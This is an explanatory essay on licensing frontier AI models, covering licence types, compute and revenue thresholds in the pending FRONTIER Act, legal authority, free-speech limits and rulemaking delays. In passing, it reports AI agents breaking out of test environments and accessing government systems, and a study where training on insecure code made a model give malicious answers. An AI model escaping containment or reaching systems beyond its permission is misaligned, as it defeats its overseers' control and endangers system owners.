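# Licensing the deployment of general-purpose AI: how licence issuers are authorised and how licences bind downstream deployers

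## What an AI licence is and who it can bind

An AI licence is permission from a legally empowered body to develop or deploy an AI system, where the law forbids doing so without it. Most proposals target general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other businesses can build into their products. Among these, they usually target frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time. A licence normally carries conditions, and the body that grants it can revoke it. Software companies also use the word "licence" for the contract terms on which customers may use a model, but those terms are private agreements.

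A licensing law forbids the release of AI models by default and permits it case by case. Liability law, disclosure rules and voluntary standards do not require a developer to get permission first. Under liability law, a court may make the developer pay afterwards if the release hurts someone. Disclosure rules oblige the developer to publish facts about the model, but it can still release the model if those facts are alarming. Voluntary standards bind only the companies that choose to follow them. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives the usual reason for licensing, which is that the harms from some advanced models could be so severe that rules that apply only after the damage would come too late.

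The starting point also determines who has to wait and who has to make the case. A model that needs a licence stays off the market while the authority decides, whereas a model subject only to a power of suspension stays on the market until an official acts. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would carry the burden of justifying the order.

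Licensing delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones, because both must wait for approval. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) would reserve it for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of mid-2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, but models have become far more capable since.

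### Licence, registration and certification

Writers on AI policy often use these three words as if they meant the same thing.

Licensing lets an authority decide whether an activity may go ahead at all. For example, a company cannot sell a new drug until the drug has been tested and the regulator has approved it.

Registration is a duty to file information before or while acting, and the authority receiving it does not judge whether the activity is safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and would risk a civil penalty of $10,000 a day if it did. This would be registration, although it resembles a licence, because the statement would cover only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the bill has no provision for rejecting it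 on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

Certification is a finding by a qualified body that a product or organisation meets a standard. It works as a licence only if the law forbids acting without it. In the US, for example, experimental aircraft need a special certification before anyone can test them, and they operate under special restrictions, as Anderljung and colleagues note. A certificate that an AI developer obtains to reassure its customers does not work as a licence, because a rival may legally sell without one.

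A scheme's official label is a poor guide to which of these it is. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous germs and toxins, requires most people who hold them to "register". It also imposes security checks, handling rules and inspections, so it works much like a licence. Smith describes an AI licensing system as one in which developers "register with a government body" that then makes them follow certain practices. The safer test is whether someone can refuse permission before the activity starts, and whether going ahead despite a refusal breaks the law.

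### The supply chain, and a hospital chatbot

Several companies are usually involved in a single AI product, and lawmakers have to decide which of them needs the licence. In an invented example, Eastmere Hospital wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. It buys one from Tarnside, a small software firm. Tarnside has no model of its own. It rents access to a general-purpose model from the company that trained it, and uses that company's tools to train the model further on nursing advice. The model runs in a data centre owned by a cloud company.

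| Role | In the Eastmere case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | The owner of the data centre | The chips and the security of the building |
| Developer | The company that trained the model | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its built-in safeguards, and who gets access |
| Downstream modifier | Tarnside | The further training and the software around the model |
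| Deployer | Eastmere Hospital | Which patients use the chatbot, for what, and under whose supervision |
| End user | The patient | The questions |

Smith sketches a separate licence for each early stage, using Microsoft and OpenAI as the example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres. OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model in them, and would then apply for another to offer the finished model to customers. In the hospital case, the cloud host and the developer would hold all three licences, and Tarnside and Eastmere would depend entirely on those licences without holding any themselves.

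The phrase "deployment licence" does not make clear who needs the licence. In most proposals the developer applies, because "deployment" means releasing the model to others. The FRONTIER Act, for example, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, and puts the resulting duties on the company that trained it. More commonly, "deployer" means the organisation that uses the model, such as a hospital. Readers therefore have to check which of the two a rule on "deployment" addresses.

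There are decent arguments for licensing either the developer or the deployer. Anderljung and colleagues think that a licence for release alone may be inadequate, and that a licence for development could usefully complement it. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers often use models internally or give them to paid testers well before then. But a hospital that deploys a chatbot decides whether it gives parking directions or advice about bleeding, and the developer may never learn which.

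Geography is another reason to bind the hospital. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer point out in *Global AI Governance* that most countries are "deployer states" with no leading developer of their own. Such a country will struggle to enforce rules against foreign developers but can readily enforce them against a local hospital. A British parliamentary inquiry, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that the majority of the most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms beyond the UK's jurisdiction. However, the party within a country's jurisdiction is often the one least able to fix the model. Eastmere, for example, can switch its chatbot off but cannot retrain the underlying model.

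Tarnside's position is the least settled, because enough further training can legally turn a modifier into a developer. Hacker and colleagues argue that, under the EU's AI Act, this should happen only where the changes significantly alter the risk, for instance by removing safety layers. They contrast this with a Californian bill that set the threshold at $10 million spent on further training. A spending test is easier to apply, but it misses cheap changes that make a model much more dangerous. Tarnside's nursing advice would probably leave it a modifier under either approach.

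### Three arrangements that share the word "authorised"

Talk of "authorised issuers" of AI licences can refer to quite different things, depending on what the state itself licenses.

In the simplest arrangement, the issuer is a public authority that licenses the model or its developer, and its refusal keeps the model off the market. The authority can license the organisation, as financial supervisors do with banks, or each activity, as drug regulators do with each new medicine. Customers would lose every model a developer offers if its only licence were withdrawn, but just one model if each had its own licence.

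In another arrangement, the state authorises a private body to certify the model or the developer, usually for a fee paid by the applicant. The EU uses private "notified bodies" in this way for many products, including higher-risk medical devices, which manufacturers cannot sell without the certificate. The private body can block deployment only if the law requires its certificate; otherwise, the certificate just gives buyers information.

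The FRONTIER Act follows neither pattern, because it would license only the organisations that assess AI developers, not the deployment of AI. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license these independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each very large frontier developer would have to hire one to assess how well it controls catastrophic risks. The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months, and would recommend corrections. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO could not block a release itself.

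Suppose an assessor finds, shortly before release, that the model behind the Eastmere chatbot gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. If the state licenses models, the authority refuses the licence, the developer cannot rent the model to Tarnside, and the hospital has to wait or buy something else. Under mandatory private certification the result is the same, unless the developer can find a more lenient certifier. If certification is voluntary, the developer may release the model without a certificate. Under the FRONTIER Act the assessor refers the matter to the Secretary, and the release remains lawful unless the Secretary issues an order. By default, that order would also cover models made by modifying the original's weights, so it could apply to Tarnside's version.

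### Where the idea came from

The idea of licensing general-purpose AI reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records that when asked which rules he would make, Altman first proposed a dedicated regulator that would license AI projects above a set level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before deployment, and independent experts to carry out audits. Senator Lindsey Graham drew a comparison with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from a commission. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, asked for a safety review before widespread release, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's.

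Christina Montgomery of IBM, the panel's dissenter, did not want a new agency and argued that rules should govern how AI is used in society. When Graham pressed her on whether such tools should need a licence, she said that some potentially should.

Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was softer than his spoken answer. He asked for "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability, which leaves open whether anyone could refuse a release. AIwire (2023) reported that some people disdained the proposal and some AI experts applauded it. One lasting reason for suspicion is that heavy licensing rules may favour companies already large enough to comply with them. Smith, who supports licensing, warns that excessive burdens could lock in a few firms' dominance.

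*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July 2023 and supplied most of the proposal's details. Its 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper presented licensing alongside two milder options: voluntary certification, and a supervisory authority that punishes breaches after the fact. It suggested government subsidies to keep compliance affordable for smaller developers. It also urged investment in safety standards and tests before strict enforcement, since rules made too early could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. That caution still applies, because an authority that cannot measure danger has little basis for granting or refusing a licence.

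In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework for AI legislation that called for licensing advanced models. Later proposals cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. The Millennium Project, a futures research group, wants national licensing systems for AGI.

### Where licensing stands in December 2026

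Few places license general-purpose AI outright. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* identifies this disclaimer as the order's most important clause. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute. Critics nonetheless call what followed de facto licensing, meaning that developers need official approval in practice though no law requires a licence. Conner (2026) uses the term in *The Many Open Questions*, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

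The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists it as pending. Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent but is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten critical gaps. Australia announced plans on 10 November for six safety and security duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there, with a regulator able to impose significant penalties. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the government has set no date for introducing the legislation.

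## Which activities need a licence and where the thresholds lie

A licence could attach to a computing cluster, a training run, a developer, the release of a finished model, a particular use of the model, or the person using it. Lawmakers must choose among these and then decide how big or dangerous the activity must be before it needs a licence.

### From the data centre to the user

Smith begins his three stages (cluster, training, deployment) with the hardware, because thieves could take a frontier model from a poorly secured cluster during training. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, also starts with hardware. It proposes a "compute licence" for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or single pieces of arithmetic, per second). About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can together reach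 that speed. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. An earlier U.S. Senate bill put frontier models, certain chips and rented computing under one oversight scheme.

Licences for data centres are the easiest kind to enforce because data centres are hard to hide. But a threshold of a hundred chips is low enough to cover universities and weather forecasters with no interest in frontier AI. Knowing who rents the chips also doesn't reveal what they are building. A developer could avoid the licence by splitting its training between smaller sites or renting chips abroad.

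ControlAI would require a separate training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train. A cluster at the threshold for a data centre licence, 10^17 operations per second, would need just over three years to reach that total, so a developer using a single site could hardly train such a model without a licensed data centre. Applicants would submit plans for managing risks, including how they would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. A training licence covers theft and internal use before release, which a release licence misses, but the authority has to decide before the model exists, so it can only judge the plans.

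A finished model can be tested at release, but Smith points out that leading developers still discover safety problems and new abilities after deployment. He suggests that licences could require continued monitoring. He also describes a compromise in which the developer needs a licence only to deploy, but must show that it trained the model safely and securely. This gives developers a reason to take care during training, though refusing the licence would not recover a stolen model.

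Licensing the developer as an organisation suits matters that vary little from model to model, such as security and staff vetting. The company also does not have to apply again for every product. The weakness is that a well-run company can still train a dangerous model.

ControlAI's third licence, the "application licence", is for companies that build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the application significantly increased the model's capabilities. In the hospital example from the previous section, Tarnside would probably get automatic approval, because training a chatbot on nursing advice adds little general ability. But bad advice about bleeding after surgery could kill a patient. A licence for medical uses would address that danger directly, but the authority would have to handle far more applicants. Such a licence also wouldn't restrict a model that can help someone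 build a weapon.

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal written when GPT-4o was among the strongest models, would license users. Anyone wanting to use an "advanced" system would first have to take a course and pass an online test, which together would take 5 to 12 hours by the proposal's estimate. An international standards body such as the ISO would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would conduct audits and impose penalties. Deployers would have to check that their users held a licence.

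The proposal mainly targets malicious use and accidents within organisations. A short course might well prevent some careless mistakes. It would do much less to prevent malicious use, because criminals can also pass a test, though the identity check might deter some of them. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers have no deployer to check them. The rule could also be unreasonably broad. If Eastmere's chatbot counted as advanced, patients might need a licence to ask it about their stitches.

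### What triggers the duty

The most common trigger for a licence requirement is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Developers plan and pay for compute in advance, so they know whether they will exceed the threshold, and inspectors can compare their figures with data-centre records. More compute has also generally produced more capable models, though the relationship is loose.

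The compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. ControlAI proposes 10^25 operations, while the pending FRONTIER Act would use 10^26. California's SB 53, already enacted, also uses 10^26, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations would take roughly 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Reaching the lower threshold would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that countries and US states still disagree on key definitions and scope, and warned that such details have often held up legislation.

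Company size usually works as a second filter. Revenue and spending show whether a company can afford audits and paperwork, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous its model is.

Measured capability comes closest to what lawmakers worry about, and the US government's 2026 framework relies on it, using a classified benchmark. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, and any measurement depends on the quality of the tests. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation was "very much in its infancy".

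ControlAI's proposal supplements its compute threshold with bans based on capability. The regulator could prohibit certain systems however little compute went into them, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, that can escape their designated environment, or that improve other AI systems. It could revoke an offender's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. Some of these bans are very broad. Developers already use their models to write code for the next ones, so a literal ban on AI improving AI would outlaw ordinary practice.

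A licence requirement can also depend on the type of use. *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes licensing users of models in the "high risk" category of the EU's AI Act, which depends largely on what people use a system for, such as healthcare or law enforcement. This fits general-purpose models badly, because the same model could require a licensed user in a hospital but not when someone asks it to help write malware, even though malicious use is one of the proposal's main targets.

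### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, bases its thresholds on both compute and size. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification by the developer.

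Any company that trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". Whenever it deployed a new or substantially modified model, it would have to publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of risk assessments. It would also have to report any critical safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights, within 72 hours.

Heavier duties depend on money, counted together with affiliated companies over the previous 36 months:

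- A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an independent audit every year, report regularly on the risks of its internal use of models, and file a disclosure statement.
- A "very large" frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would have all of those duties and would also have to hire a licensed verifier.

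Three invented companies show how the tests interact.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Status under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldwick | 4 × 10^26 | $12 billion | $30 billion | Very large frontier developer |
| Brenmoor | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | $12 billion | Frontier developer only |
| Corrie | 8 × 10^25 | $9 billion | $15 billion | Not covered |

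Every duty in the bill applies to Aldwick. Brenmoor has spent enough for the top tier, but a company must pass both money tests and Brenmoor's revenue is too low, so it only has to make the transparency and incident reports. If it sold another $31 million of services, it would become a large developer. Corrie passes both money tests but has no duties, because its model falls just short of the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. If Corrie used another 2.1 × 10^25 operations to improve that model, the total would pass the threshold and Corrie would move straight to the top tier.

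The bill's drafters tried to deal with companies like Brenmoor. The June 2026 draft identified large developers by revenue alone, at $500 million, according to *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, objects that a lab with plenty of capital and no revenue could train frontier models without any obligations under that draft, and credits the new bill with fixing this. The fix is only partial, because a lab with no sales still avoids the audit, the safety framework and the verifier, no matter how much it spends.

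The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which narrows its reach further. Aldwick would deploy its model by renting it to Tarnside or by publishing the weights. Giving the model to outside testers whose main purpose was to evaluate it, or using it only among its own staff, would not count as deployment. The bill covers internal use through other provisions, such as the large developers' risk reports, and the Secretary could also restrict internal use through emergency orders.

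### Why the filing duty is not a licence

The disclosure statement resembles a licence more than the other duties do, but it covers only a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nobody judges the model before accepting the statement. The developer would renew it every year, or sooner if the details changed, and pay a fee towards the cost of running the scheme. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

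The fine of $10,000 a day has the same limits. It would apply if a developer had no current statement on file, gave false information or failed to pay the fee on time. None of these depends on the model's safety, so Aldwick could fully meet the duty by filing a complete and honest statement about a dangerous model.

The same bill would create a real licence for verifiers. The Under Secretary could license a verifier only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate, and would have to revoke the licence for certain failures. The filing duty has no comparable provisions, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office accordingly describes it as a duty to "register".

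The fine is also small for companies of this size. A full year without filing would cost $3.65 million, while a large developer has by definition spent at least $1 billion over three years. A company might pay the fine to keep its owners secret, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to order it to comply.

### How capable models end up below the line

A fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Suppose the compute needed to match Aldwick's model halves every year. A rival would need 2 × 10^26 operations after one year and 10^26 after two. The bill applies only above 10^26, so by then the rival could build an equally capable model without having any duties under the bill. The halving rate is invented, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same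 effect.

Distillation can get there much sooner. A developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, and the smaller one picks up many of the larger one's abilities. Suppose a rival distils Aldwick's model using 2 × 10^25 operations. The result is a new model rather than a modification of Aldwick's, so on the natural reading of the bill the count restarts from zero. The rival falls far below the threshold, even though its model owes much of its ability to a training run twenty times larger. If the rival fine-tuned Aldwick's own weights instead, the original compute would still count.

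A distilled model is often weaker than the original, but it can still be dangerous if it retains the original's dangerous ability. ControlAI's lower threshold would cover this model, but not one distilled with 5 × 10^24 operations.

The FRONTIER Act mentions distilled models only in its emergency powers. If the Secretary suspended Aldwick's model, the order would by default extend to models that developers later trained largely on that model's outputs. This extension would not cover distilled models that already existed, and it would have no effect unless Aldwick's model was under an order.

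The Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years, taking into account advances in hardware and algorithms, but could only raise it. This seems backwards, because those advances are a reason to lower it. Raising it could also make sense if ordinary harmless models come to use enormous amounts of compute, but a regulator should be able to move it in either direction. In its commentary, the Canary Institute calls for a power to lower the threshold.

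### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and separately Neel Guha and colleagues, objected that licensing would entrench large firms and that governments could not enforce it against small ones.

The argument that licensing entrenches established companies rests on fixed costs and delay. A company needs lawyers, auditors and security staff whatever its size, so compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. Waiting for approval is also worse for a start-up that is running out of money than for a company already selling an earlier model. Other industries provide some evidence for this argument. *The AI Driver’s Licence*, which favours licensing, acknowledges that some trades, such as floristry, have used licences to restrict entry and raise prices.

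Licensing is hard to enforce because software is easy to copy. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they have little chance of finding everyone who has downloaded a model and trained it further. *The AI Driver's Licence* also notes that some licensing systems have pushed large parts of industries onto the black market. If reckless developers don't apply for licences, the law mostly slows down careful ones.

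Supporters reply that high thresholds do not affect small firms. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In its commentary, the Canary Institute puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

This reply answers the entrenchment objection fairly well, at least for the FRONTIER Act. A firm like Tarnside won't accidentally spend $140 million on a training run, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an annual audit. The reply works less well for ControlAI's scheme, where a start-up with $14 million to spend on computing might need a training licence and the owner of a hundred chips might need a compute licence.

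It also leaves out the effect of delay. The FRONTIER Act does not make developers wait for approval, so its tiers are poor evidence of how a true licence would affect competition. Suppose Brenmoor needed a licence for its first product and the authority took six months to decide. Brenmoor would have almost nothing to sell in the meantime, while Aldwick could keep selling the models it had already licensed. A high threshold would not help Brenmoor, which is above it.

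High thresholds exempt small developers, so they don't solve the problem of enforcing the law against them. That is acceptable as long as dangerous models are expensive to build. Once a small firm can distil one cheaply, lawmakers must either leave the firm outside the law or lower the threshold and cover many more developers, some of whom will be hard to find. A compute licence helps with large training runs but not with small ones, because even a cluster just under ControlAI's threshold could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year.

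One way to ease the conflict is to set a low threshold for registration and a high one for licensing. The Canary Institute's commentary recommends part of this approach, which is to extend the FRONTIER Act's registry to every frontier developer. Small developers would then fill in a form instead of waiting for permission, and the authority would know whose models to test. It would still need the power to stop a registered model that turned out to be dangerous, and would miss developers who never registered.

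## Where a public licensing authority gets its legal power

A licensing regime needs a threshold for which models require a licence and an authority with the legal power to refuse one. Even if officials think a model is dangerous, they cannot keep it off the market unless a law authorises them to. A developer with billions of dollars at stake will probably ask a court to check that such a law exists.

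### What the statute has to contain

Suppose a country passes a law that bars anyone from making a frontier model available to others without a licence from the AI Commissioner. The Commissioner must grant the licence unless the model creates a serious risk of mass casualties that the applicant's safeguards do not control. The Commissioner must decide within 60 days and give written reasons, and the applicant may appeal to a court. Aldwick, the largest of the invented developers in the previous section, applies for a licence, and the Commissioner refuses.

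If the law did not prohibit unlicensed release, the refusal would only be advice, and Aldwick could release the model anyway. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is in roughly this position. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible American restrictions, points out that the institute can write standards for AI but cannot enforce them or penalise companies that ignore them. A prohibition also needs a penalty large enough to deter a company of Aldwick's size.

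If the law banned unlicensed releases but named no licensing authority, nobody could lawfully grant permission, and a court would have to decide whether every release was illegal or the ban was unworkable. More realistically, several regulators might each have part of the job. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators in Britain deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them.

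If the law set no test for granting licences, the Commissioner could refuse Aldwick a licence because of its chatbot's politics, and a judge would have no standard for reviewing the refusal. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates rulemaking power. The wording of the test also determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. The invented law requires a licence *unless* the model creates a serious risk, so the Commissioner must show that the risk exists. If the Commissioner could grant a licence only when satisfied that the model was safe, a model that nobody knew how to evaluate would stay off the market.

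Procedure matters because, without a deadline, the Commissioner could block Aldwick's model by leaving its application unanswered. Aldwick would not know what to fix if the Commissioner refused the application without written reasons, and it could not get a mistake corrected without a right to appeal.

Mark and Scher add that the law should specify what a developer is entitled to, and from when. If the statute leaves this open and Aldwick spends $1 billion training a model under a training licence, it may sue, arguing that it has some legal claim to release the model.

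### Why American regulators would need a new law

Under what Mark and Scher call approval regulation, a developer must demonstrate safety before training a model, publishing its weights or selling access to it through an API (an interface that lets customers' software use a model running on the developer's computers). They conclude that no existing US agency has the power to run such a system, so Congress would have to create it.

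Mark and Scher's main reason is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to point to clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great political or economic importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to an Environmental Protection Agency plan that pushed power companies to shift from coal to cleaner sources. The Clean Air Act let the agency set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, but the Court held that this phrase did not clearly authorise it to restructure the energy market. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to AI licensing.

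A second case, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), makes it riskier for an agency to stretch an old statute. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but now they decide for themselves what the law means.

Existing regulators can still control particular uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration could demand evidence about Eastmere Hospital's chatbot if the chatbot counted as a medical device, but the agency could not decide whether the developer may release the underlying model.

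President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which helps the government secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think a generous reading of the Act might let the President make cloud companies serve government-approved customers first, or report large training runs. But the Act is meant to increase supplies of scarce materials, and model weights are hardly scarce because anyone who has them can copy them. Nobody challenged the order in court before it was revoked, so its legal basis remains untested.

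The conclusion that existing law gives no agency control over frontier models now needs some qualification, because the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal of two models in June 2026. But export controls are a weak basis for licensing every domestic release.

Congress would not have to list each measure in the statute, as long as the statute clearly covered it. The pending FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow models to be suspended in an emergency, but that power does not extend to approving ordinary releases. A Secretary of Commerce who tried to require release licences by regulation would therefore probably lose in court.

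### Licensing and freedom of speech

Even a clear statute has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are particularly suspicious of "prior restraints", which block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Requiring a licence to release a model could be a prior restraint if the model or its output counts as speech.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on that. The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s and needed a government licence to export it. A federal court held that his source code was speech because researchers use code to exchange ideas. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not extend this protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. The case does not bind other courts.

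Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which are a vast collection of numbers that nobody reads as an argument. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, as an amplified form of the user's own speech.

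On this reasoning, the three kinds of approval carry different risks:

- **Training.** A training licence restricts a computation, and nobody has published anything yet. It seems the easiest to defend, unless it also restricts what engineers may say about their methods.
- **Weight release.** Refusing permission stops a publication, but the published object resembles machine code more than an essay.
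- **API access.** Refusal takes away a tool that people use to write and to find information, so the protection of outputs matters most here.

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will protect models strongly, but they think approval regulation can survive. Courts accept licences that affect speech if the scheme has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The invented law meets all four conditions. Many licensing proposals make the developer prove that its model is safe, which is harder to reconcile with the last requirement. Lawmakers could make the developer supply the evidence and still require the authority to justify any refusal.

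The procedural safeguards may not be necessary if the law is "content-neutral", meaning that it does not single out particular topics or opinions. Such a law has to be substantially related to an important government interest, which is a fairly low bar. Mark and Scher note that courts have often upheld restrictions on what software does. For example, one court upheld an indictment for unlawfully exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors, and others have upheld limits on code for making untraceable guns.

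The best counter-argument is that speech and conduct are very hard to separate in a language model, because almost all it does is produce text. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon evaluates the content of its answers, and making the model pass could also change what it says about other things. Mark and Scher acknowledge this and cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations. If a court agreed that the tests regulate content, it would apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Governments rarely meet that standard.

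Mark and Scher's reply relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts may accept restrictions based on uncertain future harms. They expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of human control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

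*Holder* fits less closely than this suggests. It concerned help given directly to named terrorist groups, and the Court left people free to speak independently in those groups' favour. A released model is available to everyone, and most of its users have no dangerous purpose. A narrow test of whether a model helps with mass-casualty weapons therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving strict scrutiny, while a broad requirement that a model be "aligned" would be much more likely to be struck down.

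The government's evidence has improved since Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated AI causing destruction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. Testing for that behaviour involves examining actions on a computer network, so a court could more easily treat the test as content-neutral.

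A licence that required a developer to keep its research secret would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat such a requirement as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Their main example of the government succeeding is a 1979 case in which a court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

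### How long it takes to write the rules

A statute can create a licence without specifying every test a model must pass, leaving the agency to write the details. Mark and Scher think this delegation is the largest obstacle to approval regulation, bigger than the First Amendment.

For an important new rule, the usual process runs as follows:

1. The agency drafts the rule and gathers evidence for it. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence.
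2. A White House office reviews the draft for up to 90 days.
3. The agency publishes the draft and takes public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days but sometimes for 180.
4. The agency responds to the comments and writes a final version.
5. The White House office reviews the final version for up to another 90 days.

If both reviews take their full time, the waiting periods alone total 210 to 240 days, or 360 for a complex rule. If a new kind of model made the Commissioner's test useless on 1 January, a replacement could not take effect on that schedule until the end of July, even if it were drafted that same day.

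The Paperwork Reduction Act adds another approval process whenever an agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 because their total leaves out a final 60-day review. Agencies can do some of this work while they write the rule, so the approval process need not add its full length to the time rulemaking takes.

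An agency can avoid this delay by skipping public comment for "good cause", and rules about military or foreign affairs are exempt. After the attacks of September 2001, the aviation authorities used the good-cause exception for a rule on revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security risk. A court upheld this even though the rule did not come out until 2003. But another court blocked the mask requirement for public transport during the Covid-19 pandemic, partly because the health agency had misused the same exception.

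Mark and Scher want Congress to write exemptions into the licensing law, which would be safer than leaving the agency to improvise them. But without public comments, small developers and outside researchers would lose a chance to point out a bad test before it blocks anyone. Congress could reduce this problem by letting an urgent new test take effect immediately, but requiring the agency to take comments afterwards and revise the test by a fixed date.

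### Choosing the agency

In a 2024 article on licensing, Gregory Smith considers placing an American licensing authority in the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency. He concentrates on expertise, resources and speed. Independence also matters, because the authority may have to refuse a model that the President or a powerful company wants released.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
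|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Export controls on advanced chips; AI testing and standards | The President can dismiss its head, and it also promotes American business | Quickest to start |
| Energy | National laboratories, supercomputers and nuclear secrets | The President can dismiss its head, and its laboratories work with AI companies | Could test models early, but would need a new licensing office |
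| New agency | Would have to recruit almost everyone | Depends on how Congress protects its leaders and budget | Slowest to start |

Part of Smith's case for Commerce no longer applies, because it relied on duties that Biden's executive order had given the department. Commerce's experience with export controls did not depend on that order. Energy has the better claim for AI tests involving nuclear weapons, because the testers need to know secrets that most AI researchers aren't allowed to see.

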